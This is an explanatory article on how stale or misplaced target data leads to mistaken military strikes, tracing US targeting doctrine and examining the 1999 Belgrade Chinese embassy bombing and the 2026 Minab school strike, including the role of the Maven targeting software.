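# Data and information errors that led to mistaken military strikes

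## How intelligence about a target becomes a strike

Some military strikes hit the wrong people or the wrong building because the information behind them was wrong, even though the weapon worked as intended. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had the right street address for their intended target, a Yugoslav military procurement office, but placed it at the wrong spot on the map, and outdated databases did not reveal the mistake. In 2026, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in a building that records still listed as a naval base.

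From the ground, strikes caused by information errors can look like strikes with other causes. A bomb whose guidance fails lands somewhere nobody chose. In a deliberate attack on civilians, the attackers know what they are hitting. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, defines collateral damage as unintentional or incidental harm to people or objects that are not lawful military targets. A commander may foresee this harm, weigh it against the military gain and accept it. These categories can overlap. If a commander accepts a risk to two night guards and a dozen families turn out to be sheltering in the building, the decision to accept collateral damage was based on wrong information. Even when a mistake is honest, the people who made it may not have taken enough care.

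Information about a target can go wrong in five ways before a strike. The label may be false, meaning that a record gives the wrong function for a place, often because the record is stale (once correct but now out of date). The location may be false, as when an accurate description of one building is recorded with the coordinates of another. The identity may be wrong because staff have joined records that belong to two different people or objects; specialists call the decision whether two records refer to the same thing entity resolution. The interpretation may be wrong even when the data are good, as when a viewer mistakes farm tools for rifles in a clear drone picture. Finally, a warning may fail to arrive, so that the people about to strike a building do not know it is a clinic, even though somebody else does.

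Software increasingly reads the same records as the human staff. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and an AI agent is a language model that can call tools, search records and take steps toward a goal. An agent that answers from documents it fetches will repeat a wrong entry if it accepts it as correct, but it could also compare more records than any analyst has time for. Whether it repeats an error or catches it depends on where in the process the error entered.

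### A planned target

US forces follow a six-phase targeting cycle. The commander sets objectives and guidance, staff develop and rank possible targets, specialists match weapons to them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and fly the missions, and analysts assess the result. The phases can overlap. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) still has lessons on all six. The kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, runs inside this cycle.

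The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against. It can be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual. Identifying a target therefore depends on knowing its function, which is harder to see in images than its other characteristics. The Joint Chiefs say that functional characteristics "are often difficult to discern" and that analysts have to infer them from known facts.

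Suppose analysts suspect a warehouse on the edge of a town of holding missile parts. The suspicion will come from imagery, signals intelligence such as intercepted calls, human informants, or some mixture of these. The Joint Chiefs present a September 2003 operation in the Sami Ghar mountains of Afghanistan as a model of combining these sources. A collection manager directed all three kinds of source at one target until a pattern emerged, and an AC-130 gunship then identified the target and attacked. The account's figure of eight enemy dead comes from the attackers' own assessment.

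Each source of intelligence about a suspected weapons warehouse can be wrong. An analyst may mistake long crates for missile casings, the phone in an intercepted call may have changed hands, and an informant may have meant another warehouse across the canal. Agreement between sources helps only when they are independent. If the caller is only repeating the informant's rumour, the call adds no evidence.

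Staff then plan strikes from a target database, which records facilities, their functions and their locations. The United States has long used the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which Defense One (2024) describes as the Pentagon's main repository of information about other countries' militaries and infrastructure. A facility's entry has an identifier called the Basic Encyclopedia number (covered in the Joint Targeting School's student guide) and a code for what the facility does (the Defense Intelligence Agency has a reference document on these codes).

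A label error does the most harm in the code, because staff may start from the enemy's missile force as a whole rather than from a fresh report about a building. They break the force down into launchers, fuel stores, command links and roads, then look for places that fit. In that kind of search, a wrong or outdated code can lead staff to propose a building as a target with no new evidence about it. A bare code also doesn't show whether somebody checked it last month or twenty years ago. The reader needs provenance, the recorded origin and date of a piece of information, to know that.

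Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* describes the MIDB as more than 30 years old and manually intensive. The Defense Intelligence Agency has been developing its successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), since 2018. MARS includes new AI tools, and in 2024 an agency spokesman told Defense One that it was expected to be fully operational in 2026, about a year late. A better system makes it easier to find and correct entries, but imported entries can still be wrong, so someone still has to check the sites themselves.

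Once the warehouse becomes a candidate, staff open an electronic target folder, a set of web pages and links that gathers the intelligence, operational, planning and legal material on one entity under its identifier. They then develop the target through basic, intermediate and advanced stages, each of which requires a minimum set of data. Because the material is filed by identifier, one wrong match brings another building's photographs and reports into the folder, where they look like corroboration. Regional commands also keep folders ready for their contingency plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect staff to update this material continuously, but a folder that nobody has needed for years could easily contain an outdated record.

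Someone must then convert "the warehouse" into coordinates. For weapons that explode, the standard is the joint desired point of impact, a three-dimensional position that a certified analyst has measured and that has its own code. Measuring the position this way prevents many errors, such as those from reading a coordinate off a coarse map, but the analyst can still measure the wrong building. An exact position for the wrong building is, if anything, more dangerous than a rough one, because later staff may mistake its precision for confidence in the target.

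### Vetting, law and the no-strike list

In vetting, intelligence agencies outside the command review whether the staff have characterised the target's function properly, a check meant to catch false labels. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* names the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency among them. Before vetting, the folder must contain at least minimal entries on collateral damage and on what intelligence a strike would gain or lose.

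Under the 2018 doctrine, however, vetting is optional. A commander starts it for targets that seem at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argue that vetting every target would strain the agencies and take analysts away from the risky ones. This is reasonable when analysts are scarce, but it works only if the commander can tell which targets are risky, and a stale record looks ordinary to anyone with no reason to doubt it. The agencies' answers are meant to make the uncertainty clear and do not bind the commander.

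The target must then be validated. A board or similar body confirms that the target serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement, and a military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises the commander on the law. If the folder describes a missile store, the lawyer will properly conclude that the target is lawful. Legal review tests the reasoning from the facts in the folder, so it catches a factual error only if somebody asks where those facts came from.

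A target can pass several reviews without anyone checking the most important claim about it, which is what the site is used for. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several checks fail together because they rely on the same faulty source. If five reviewers all rely on the same function code, they provide no more assurance about the site's use than one reviewer would.

Staff also check the warehouse against the no-strike list, which holds places that the law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) set out the policy for the list, and a July 2024 edition replaced it. Under the 2018 doctrine, staff update the list continuously. But the check finds a place only if someone has entered it at the right coordinates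 in the copy the planners use. A school that opened last year may be missing. Aid organisations send deconfliction notifications, which give the locations of humanitarian sites or the routes of convoys so that armed forces do not attack them, and the office that receives one may never pass it on. If the keepers of the list use the same database as the targeting staff, the military code that puts a building among the targets will also keep it off the no-strike list.

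### From the damage estimate to the launch

Before approval, an analyst estimates the harm to people and property around the warehouse. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) sets out five levels of estimate: initial, general, weaponeering, refined and casualty analysis. The analyst can stop at an early level if that settles the estimate. Weaponeering means working out which weapon, and how many, will produce the effect the commander wants. The analyst also uses the collateral effects radius, the distance within which a given weapon may do unintended harm. To qualify, analysts take a five-day course and must score at least 80 percent on both a practical and a written exam.

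The training is serious, but the method for estimating civilian harm depends on accurate information. An analyst who believes that a building stores missile parts has no reason to count pupils or patients in it. If the records show nothing civilian nearby, the estimate may stop at the first level, so the buildings with the poorest records may get the least scrutiny. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no commander should authorise a strike on the numbers alone, and they require the defense secretary or the president to approve strikes above a set level of expected harm. An estimate that mistakenly falls below that level will not trigger the referral.

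Commanders now have to weigh the warehouse against other targets for the available aircraft and missiles. Component commands nominate targets, staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list, and the joint force commander approves, changes or rejects it. Orders then go out to the units. Because the target folders are thick, targeting staff condense each one into a short brief on the target, the weapons needed, the expected collateral damage and the likely losses on the way. Doubts tend to get lost in these summaries. "Probable missile storage, one source, four years old" can become "missile storage" without anyone intending to mislead, and the pilot or missile crew never sees the longer version. The Joint Chiefs want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if a long time has passed since validation.

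Positive identification, which comes before launch, is reasonable certainty that the object a crew is about to attack is a lawful target. The methods listed in the doctrine include visual recognition, the target's electronic emissions, and friend-or-foe systems that query an aircraft or vehicle. These methods work much better for tanks and fighter aircraft, whose shape and signals largely establish what they are, than for buildings. A pilot can confirm that a roof matches the one in the target folder without learning who is under it, and with a long-range missile there may be no pilot over the target to look.

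After the strike, analysts assess whether it had the intended effect. Part of that assessment covers physical damage, and a destroyed warehouse counts as a success on that measure regardless of what it contained.

The Pentagon has acknowledged how much can depend on the early, routine stages of this work. In their 2016 manual, *Target Development Standards*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned in bold type that, in extreme cases, a lack of due diligence could have negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies, as Aftergood (2016) noted in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*. The 230-page manual included a sample checklist for staff.

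### A target that appears suddenly

US forces use dynamic targeting when there is no time to spend weeks building a target folder, as when a truck stops beside a road and begins to unload something long and metallic. It normally covers the current 24 hours and can leave only minutes for a decision. Some dynamic targets are already on a list and have become reachable. Others are unexpected and may have no database entry or measured aimpoint, and may not have been vetted.

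Staff work through six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. They detect something, use sensors to locate and identify it, and estimate how long it will stay in view. They keep sensors on it while others choose a weapon, check restrictions, clear the area of friendly forces and weigh the risk. Someone with the authority then decides whether to strike and, if so, the order goes out. The Joint Chiefs of Staff hold dynamic targets to the same general standards of diligence as planned ones but accept less detail. A dynamic target counts as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements.

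The speed changes which errors are likely. A twenty-year-old function code matters less when the evidence is a live picture. Errors of interpretation and identity matter far more, because a few people must quickly decide what the picture means and whether this truck is the one from yesterday's intercept. Confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes, is also more likely in these conditions. Once somebody has said "launcher" on the radio, a man walking quickly can look as if he is preparing to fire. Planned strikes are open to the same bias because their targets also pass through these six steps, mostly to confirm decisions that others have already made.

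Under the doctrine, staff at the find step may conclude that an object is not a target, and then discard it or add it to the no-strike list. They may also record it as unknown and keep looking. But for time-sensitive targets, the most urgent class, the joint force commander can accept a higher risk in advance. One example the Joint Chiefs give of such a target is an enemy leader whose location has just been discovered.

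The shortage of time in dynamic strikes hampers warnings most. In a planned strike, there are days or weeks for a message that a building is a clinic to reach the target folder or the no-strike list. In a dynamic strike, a warning has to reach the person deciding, or the crew, while the target is still in view, and the aid worker who could send it usually doesn't know that anyone is watching.

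## The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999: a wrong address confirmed by outdated databases

Staff had about three weeks to check the target that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. They determined its coordinates in mid-April 1999, during NATO's air campaign to stop Yugoslavia's repression in Kosovo, and a US B-2 bomber attacked shortly before midnight on 7 May. The crew flew the mission as planned, and the satellite-guided bombs hit the building at those coordinates.

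The US account of what went wrong comes mainly from three officials. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (Pickering, 1999) gives the findings that Pickering presented to the Chinese government in June as President Clinton's envoy. Five weeks later, CIA director Tenet and deputy defense secretary Hamre testified to the House intelligence committee. *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (Tenet, 1999) explains how the CIA misplaced the target, and *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* (Hamre, 1999) explains how the Pentagon came to approve it.

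The bombs killed three Chinese journalists: Shao Yunhuan, Xu Xinghu and Xu's wife, Zhu Ying. Pickering counted 20 injured embassy staff, while *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists 21 injured diplomatic personnel. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, gives 27, the number of injured people covered by a US compensation payment. That count may include people outside the diplomatic staff.

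Accounts of the weapons also vary. China first reported three missiles, according to the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest over Attack* (1999), while Hess's *Secret CIA Document Spelled Out Intelligence Failures* (2000) refers to two bombs. Both governments later put the number at five, and the Chinese ministry added that four exploded right away.

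Pickering and Tenet put the intended target about 300 metres from the embassy, and Salon (2000) gives the same distance as 330 yards. Wikipedia's *United States bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade* gives 440 metres, which may come from measuring between different points on the two sites, but the official figure has better support.

### The search for number 2

The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the armed forces. In March 1999 US commanders in Europe were looking for more targets, and CIA staff suggested the directorate. The agency usually advised the military on which kinds of target mattered. Tenet testified that it had never before put together a complete target package, including coordinates, on its own and had no written procedure for doing so. According to Dumbaugh, this was the only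 target the CIA selected in the 78-day campaign.

The CIA had a street address for its target, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade. In the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* (1999), officials told reporters that several sources had supplied the address and that it was probably right. But a satellite-guided bomb needs coordinates, so someone in a Washington office had to work out where number 2 was.

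The officer who took on the job had two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a 1997 map from the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), the US government's mapmaker. None of them showed the directorate. The 1989 map was made before the embassy moved to New Belgrade in 1996, and the 1996 map did not show the embassy at either site. The 1997 map, which served as the base map, had no street numbers. It still showed the embassy in Old Belgrade, about four miles from its new home, and an unidentified building at the new site.

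To fill the gap, the officer adapted two land navigation techniques that the US Army teaches, intersection and resection. In resection, a lost soldier takes compass bearings to two landmarks that are on the map, draws lines back from them, and finds his own position where the lines cross. In intersection, observers at two known positions take bearings to a distant object, such as a radio mast, which lies where the two lines cross. Both methods work because the bearings are measured on the real terrain.

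The officer in Washington had no bearings and used house numbers instead. According to Pickering, the officer started with three buildings whose addresses were known: the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile east of Bulevar Umetnosti. The officer marked them on the 1997 map, drew parallel lines from them across Bulevar Umetnosti, and gave each crossing point the number of the known address on that line. The officer then used these numbers to identify a building as number 2.

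The sketch below, with invented numbers, shows how this can go wrong.

```
Known street           2      12      22      32      42
                       |
                       |  line drawn across the map
                       v
Target street
  numbers assumed      2      12      22      32      42
  numbers on doors     32     22      12      2
```

The line from number 2 on the known street leads to number 32 on the target street, because the target street is numbered from the other end. The true number 2 is three blocks away. The method works only if parallel streets are numbered from the same end, their numbers rise at the same rate, odd and even numbers stay on the same sides, and the sequence continues when a street changes its name. Pickering told the Chinese government that a number of these assumptions were wrong in New Belgrade. The building the officer picked was on a small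 side street, not on the boulevard.

Tenet objected to using these techniques for air strikes because they give only an approximate position. A soldier on foot can correct for the error once he sees the place, but nobody does this for a satellite-guided bomb. The size of the error is also hard to predict. A line drawn one degree off strays by about 28 metres over a mile, so careless drawing alone would hardly explain a 300-metre miss, but a wrong guess about the street numbering can put the estimated position at the far end of the street.

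Hamre added that location errors are much easier to catch for some targets than for others. An oil refinery is recognisable from the air, so an analyst with a rough position can correct the coordinates, but an office building in a large city looks like its neighbours, which makes an error harder to notice.

### Why every check passed

The CIA reviewed the proposed target at three meetings, but nobody explained or asked how the officer had found the building. The package therefore went to the military with no warning that the location was an estimate, and the identification, in Tenet's words, "took on the mantle of fact". Tenet admitted that he would have approved the package if it had reached him, because he would have assumed that his staff had already settled such questions.

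Several intelligence agencies were supposed to evaluate any target developed in Washington before it went for approval, but some of these reviews did not take place. The CIA sent this target to the Pentagon and, for information, to its representative at European Command, the US headquarters for operations in Europe. European Command then submitted it for approval. Pentagon reviewers now saw what looked like a finished package from the field, and they accepted its location without asking how anyone had established it.

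Satellite pictures did not help analysts identify the building's occupants. Officials at the May briefing described a building of five or six storeys with a lower, warehouse-like block beside it and a fence around the site. Analysts saw no flag or seal, and a procurement headquarters could easily have looked like this. They also found that the building's outline matched the map, but the match was not evidence of who worked there.

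European Command staff checked the coordinates on the target data sheet against those a NIMA analyst had entered in a database for the same target. This could have caught a typing error, but not the Washington officer's choice of the wrong building. Both Pickering and Tenet called the process circular.

The check against the no-strike list had the best chance of catching the error, since the building at the coordinates was an embassy. It failed because the list had the embassy's old address. In a message to its staff a week after the bombing, the CIA (1999) acknowledged that the databases of the Defense Intelligence Agency, NIMA and European Command all lacked the correct location. Pickering explained that the agencies had not built their target and no-strike databases independently, so the outdated address had spread from one to another. Because of this common-cause failure, staff who consulted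 several databases were in effect relying on a single record that was three years out of date.

The embassy's correct address was in the Belgrade phone book and the diplomatic list, and US officials had visited the new building several times. On 10 May officials said they had found no message reporting the embassy's move. Investigators later found a 1997 intelligence report with the correct address, but it was on another subject, and nobody had copied the address into a database.

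Tenet blamed this on priorities. The agencies built their databases to catalogue targets, and embassies were not targets. Managers treated database upkeep as unrewarding work and cut it first when money was short. According to Hess, Tenet's own secret strategy paper from March 1999 had called for keeping databases accurate continuously instead of rushing to update them in a crisis. At Tenet's hearing, Representative Nancy Pelosi cited one agency's statement that Yugoslavia had had the lowest intelligence priority. Tenet vehemently disagreed, but he later conceded that database upkeep might not have received the same high priority as other intelligence work on the Balkans.

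The estimate of civilian harm used the same data. Hamre told the committee that planners noticed an athletic facility near the target and attacked at midnight partly so that nobody would be in it. This precaution protected only the places they knew about. The embassy contained living quarters, as the Los Angeles Times' *CIA 'Nominated' Target NATO Mistakenly Hit* reported, so staff were likely to be at home at midnight.

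That night, aircraft also bombed the Hotel Yugoslavia, which was across the street from the embassy, according to Salon. At the May briefing, an official acknowledged that the embassy had not come up in the validation of another nearby target struck that night. That target was probably the hotel, in which case a second review of the same few blocks also missed the embassy.

The senior officers who approved the strike asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how much destroying it would matter, and how to limit other damage. Hamre testified that they did not normally ask whether the coordinates were right, because they assumed someone had already settled that. The bomber crew could not see a flag at night from their altitude.

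Tenet argued that a correct database entry for the embassy would have exposed the mistake, and he was probably right. But a reporter at the May briefing pointed out that the misplaced target could have been some other building. If the officer's line had led to an ordinary office block, even a perfect no-strike list would have raised no alarm, because the block would not have been on it. Hamre identified a more basic problem, which was that the target folder included no explanation of how the analyst had found the location. He testified that senior officers would have questioned the location if it had.

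### A doubt that stopped in Naples

A second CIA officer, whose job had nothing to do with this target, suspected that the coordinates were wrong. He had learned of the nomination by chance and remembered information from a few years earlier that put the directorate a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at the US task force headquarters in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that tended to support his suspicion.

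He did not pass it on before leaving for two days of training. According to Tenet, he did not yet know that the building was on the list of targets to be bombed. When he returned to his office on the afternoon of Friday 7 May, he learned that the strike was set for that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to on Tuesday, but another officer in Naples told him that the aircraft was already on its way.

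Recollections of that last call differ. The CIA officer said he had tried to convey that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters. The people in Naples understood him to mean that it might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate site belonging to the directorate, so they saw no reason to call off the strike. The committee interviewed both sides separately and attributed the episode to miscommunication.

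Officers in Naples had the authority to stop the strike. Hamre testified that commanders had halted several others during the campaign when late information raised a problem. But nobody took the doubt to a senior officer in Naples or at the CIA, and the CIA officer had no designated channel for raising it. He was working from memory, outside his own duties, and using whatever telephone contacts he had.

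Julian Dixon, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a successful call would not have vindicated the system, because it would have depended on luck. Dixon was right, but little extra information was needed to prevent the strike. The officer never suspected that the target was an embassy. He knew only that the directorate was somewhere else, and that would have been enough to save the building if others had heeded his warning.

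### Mistake or deliberate attack

Many people in China did not believe this explanation. Dumbaugh describes state-run newspapers calling the bombing deliberate punishment for China's opposition to NATO's intervention, and tens of thousands of people protesting outside the missions of the US and other NATO countries. The foreign ministry told Pickering that the explanation was far from convincing and that it could not accept that the bombing was a mistake. It demanded a fuller investigation and severe punishment for those responsible. The ministry's account does not name a motive for the bombing.

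The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and the two governments agreed on a further $28 million for the embassy building. In April 2000, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, according to press reports cited by Dumbaugh. China rejected the US explanation again within days. On the 25th anniversary of the bombing, China's president, Xi Jinping, wrote in a Serbian newspaper that NATO had "brazenly bombed" the embassy, the Durango Herald reported.

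On 17 October 1999 the Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen reported that NATO had attacked the embassy on purpose. *Nato bombed Chinese deliberately* (Sweeney, Holsoe and Vulliamy, 1999) cited military and intelligence sources in Europe and the United States who said that NATO had removed the embassy from a list of prohibited targets after detecting it sending signals for the Yugoslav army. According to the article, three more NATO officers confirmed this: a flight controller in Naples, an intelligence officer in Macedonia who monitored Yugoslav radio traffic, and a senior officer at headquarters in Brussels. The officer in Macedonia also said that the signals had vanished for 24 hours after NATO bombed President Slobodan Milosevic's residence on 23 April, according to The Irish Times' *Britain denies Chinese embassy bombed deliberately by NATO*. The British government denied the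 report.

The Observer returned to the story in November. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *Fresh evidence that NATO's bombing of Chinese embassy in Belgrade was deliberate* (1999), the newspaper treated the accuracy of the strike as a warning to Milosevic not to seek outside help. But accuracy is poor evidence of intent here, because satellite-guided bombs go to the coordinates that planners give them. They would have hit the embassy just as precisely if the planners had mistaken it for something else.

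US officials denied that anyone at any level had intended to hit the embassy. Pickering argued that bombing it made no sense because Washington wanted China's support in the UN Security Council for a settlement in Kosovo. This gave the president good reason not to order the attack, but it is weaker evidence about the motives of an officer hunting for radio transmitters. Pickering also pointed out that some of the errors dated back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war. That makes a plot to falsify the databases very unlikely, but it does not rule out that somebody who knew the true location let the strike go ahead.

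The telephone calls are better evidence of a mistake. If planners had knowingly chosen the embassy, officers in Naples would have had little reason to discuss whether the building was the directorate's headquarters or one of its other sites. The committee's interviews with the caller and the people he called support that explanation. Hamre, who said he had read thousands of pages and interviewed dozens of people, found no sign that anyone had known the building was the embassy.

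The two accounts also disagree about NATO's list of prohibited targets. In the Observer's account, NATO removed the embassy from the list to permit the attack, so the list must have protected the building in New Belgrade. According to the US officials, every relevant database still placed the embassy in Old Belgrade, so the new building had no protection to remove. A copy of the list from April 1999 showing the new address, or an order to delete the entry, would badly damage the official account. The Observer's case relied on unnamed officers.

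Sceptics are still troubled that the CIA's only target of the campaign was also, according to Hamre's testimony, the only one of more than 900 that staff had put at the wrong location while developing it. His claim was provisional, because investigators had not yet found the cause of 14 of the campaign's 30 incidents of unintended damage when he testified. An ordinary explanation is that an agency doing this work alone for the first time, without a procedure, was more likely to make an elementary mistake than the military staff who did it every day. On this account, it was bad luck that the wrong building was an embassy, and China's in particular.

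A mistake is the better-supported explanation. William Arkin, a military analyst interviewed by Salon, also believed that the CIA had picked the wrong building. But the investigators worked for the government that had dropped the bombs, and the House committee kept names and some details secret. Outsiders have largely had to trust the officials' description of what the officer drew on the map.

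## The Minab school, 2026: a building still listed as a naval base

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town near the Strait of Hormuz. The building had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that reports to Iran's supreme leader, and had since become a school. Unlike in the Belgrade bombing, where planners had wanted a different building, the missiles apparently hit the building that planners had chosen, but its record was out of date. Outsiders can check more of the Minab case than of the Belgrade bombing because commercial satellites photographed the building's change of use.

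Anyone can examine the satellite images, the school's website and the videos of the attack. US officials have confirmed very little on the record. Nearly everything known about the US military's records, software and decisions comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and the Pentagon has published no report against which to check their accounts.

### How part of the base became a school

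Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the building and the base form a single compound in satellite images from 2013. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports a wall between the two in images from mid-2015. The New York Times (2026) reported that watchtowers near the building had disappeared, that the school had gained three public entrances, and that a sports field had been painted on the asphalt and the walls coloured blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation, dates the end of the work on the walls and entrances to 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls and play markings.

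Officials briefed on the US inquiry told the New York Times that the building had not always been a school and that they did not know exactly when the school opened. Reuters concluded that the building had been a school since at least 2018. The school's website had photographs of girls in pink and white uniforms, and a local business listing had a picture of a "Girls School" sign in the alley. A satellite image from December 2025 appeared to show people gathered in the yard.

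The school kept some ties to the military. It was one of 59 schools in a network affiliated with the IRGC, and its website gave its address as "behind Asef Brigade", a missile unit under the IRGC navy. These ties may have made the site look more military in records. But a school sponsored by an armed force is still a civilian building unless troops use it for military purposes, and no US official has publicly claimed that troops used this one that way.

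According to officials who spoke to Bloomberg, one US analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database the military uses to develop targets, so the entry there stayed the same. The Decoder, summarising an earlier Bloomberg report, adds that staff reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. Similarly, a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address of the Belgrade embassy, but nobody copied it into the targeting database.

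A review can miss a building's conversion if it checks the wrong things. A reviewer who asked only whether the building still stood at its coordinates, or whether the IRGC still used the compound, could have answered yes in good faith. The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the wall and the painted playground were already there. Planners would then already have had an image of a school, and newer imagery would have helped only if someone had examined it to see how the building was being used.

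### The attack and the number of dead

Local media reported the attack at about 10:45 a.m. The US Navy released pictures of the destroyer USS Spruance launching a Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile, that same day. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the base and the school. It found no other strikes within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March, which suggests that planners chose these buildings specifically.

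Reuters concluded that the munitions included at least one Tomahawk. Bloomberg reported that two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds, while Fox News mentioned reports of two air strikes about 40 minutes apart. The Reuters and Bloomberg figures are compatible because Reuters counted explosions across the whole compound, while Bloomberg counted only the missiles that hit the school.

There is good public evidence that the missiles were American. Reuters showed five munitions experts a video of a missile hitting another building in the compound. One thought it was a glide bomb and the other four thought it was probably a Tomahawk. One analyst pointed out that neither Israel nor Iran has a missile of that type. President Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have Tomahawks, but no US official has offered evidence for this. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University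 of California, Berkeley, examined Iranian photographs of missile parts and found no sign that anyone had manipulated or generated them. Reuters could not confirm that the parts came from the school.

Iranian state media reported that the attack killed 168 children and 14 teachers. The Iranian Red Crescent put the total at 175, and Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, and Bloomberg reported more than 150, including at least 123 children. State media's figures include only 14 adults, while Amnesty's imply 36. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes how the group documented victims by name and age from public sources. The Associated Press used that work in reporting that the strike killed more than 100 schoolchildren. A list of names is better evidence than an official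 total, so the lower figures are the safer minimum.

### What US officials have said publicly

At a Pentagon press conference on 4 March, the US military displayed a map of its strikes in Iran. The map did not name Minab, but one of its red diamonds was where the town is. This is the closest the Pentagon has come to acknowledging the strike. White House spokesperson Anna Kelly told NPR that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians" (Michigan Public, 2026). Defense secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth once the Pentagon had it.

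Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which carried out the attack, told the House Armed Services Committee on 19 May that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base" (Washington Examiner, *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*, 2026). According to Stewart and Zengerle (2026), he said this made the investigation complex and that it was nearly finished.

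Reuters could not establish whether the IRGC was still using the base. If Cooper is right, that explains why planners were interested in the compound and why a quick look at it might have shown nothing wrong. But it does not make the school a lawful target, because by then a wall separated the school from the base and it had its own entrances.

Trump first blamed Iran, then said he wasn't certain who was responsible, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings, according to KTNV. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a US mistake might have been the cause, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible.

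The claim that outdated data caused the strike comes from anonymous officials. On 11 March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Washington Post (2026) cited a US official and a person familiar with the targeting, and two officials told The Intercept, in *Pentagon Report* (2026), that the US military carried out the attack. These outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Satellite images support their accounts on the central point, since a record that still described the building as a naval facility in 2026 was certainly out of date. But outsiders cannot check who saw that record or what they knew about its age.

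### How the school got onto the first day's target list

A former senior defense official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* that specialised analysts designate buildings as potential targets years ahead, with several layers of oversight. Once a building is in the database, however, it may go without another review until commanders consider a strike, so the last check before an attack may be the only one in a decade.

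The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that in late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and that planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The IRGC's navy was high on Central Command's list, and the Minab building was a candidate because its record still classified it as an IRGC facility.

Planners did much of this work in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting-support software. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference on 12 March that Maven gathered radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. Staff also used it to find the unit best placed to strike a target and to generate attack options,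 including routes and munitions. Commanders had previously consulted eight or nine separate systems.

Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets and assess how each one served the operation's objectives. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. The Minab site went into the system with other potential targets and was among those recommended for the first day. On this account, Maven took an old label as input and helped turn it into a recommendation, but did not mislabel the school itself. The software combined more than 150 data inputs, but this could have exposed the mistake only if a person or program had compared the label with the recent pictures.

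The time saved may also have removed an informal check. When staff spent hours on a list, they had reason to open the files and might have noticed a playground, though this is far from certain, since earlier reviews with more time had missed it. Central Command's civilian harm mitigation team, which the Pentagon had cut from ten people to one, did not review the site either.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Checking them was less difficult than that rate suggests, because staff compiled the list before the strikes began. If we assume that an analyst needed half an hour to compare each record with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for a dozen people. Analysts are busy in the week before a war, but checking the final list was not impossible.

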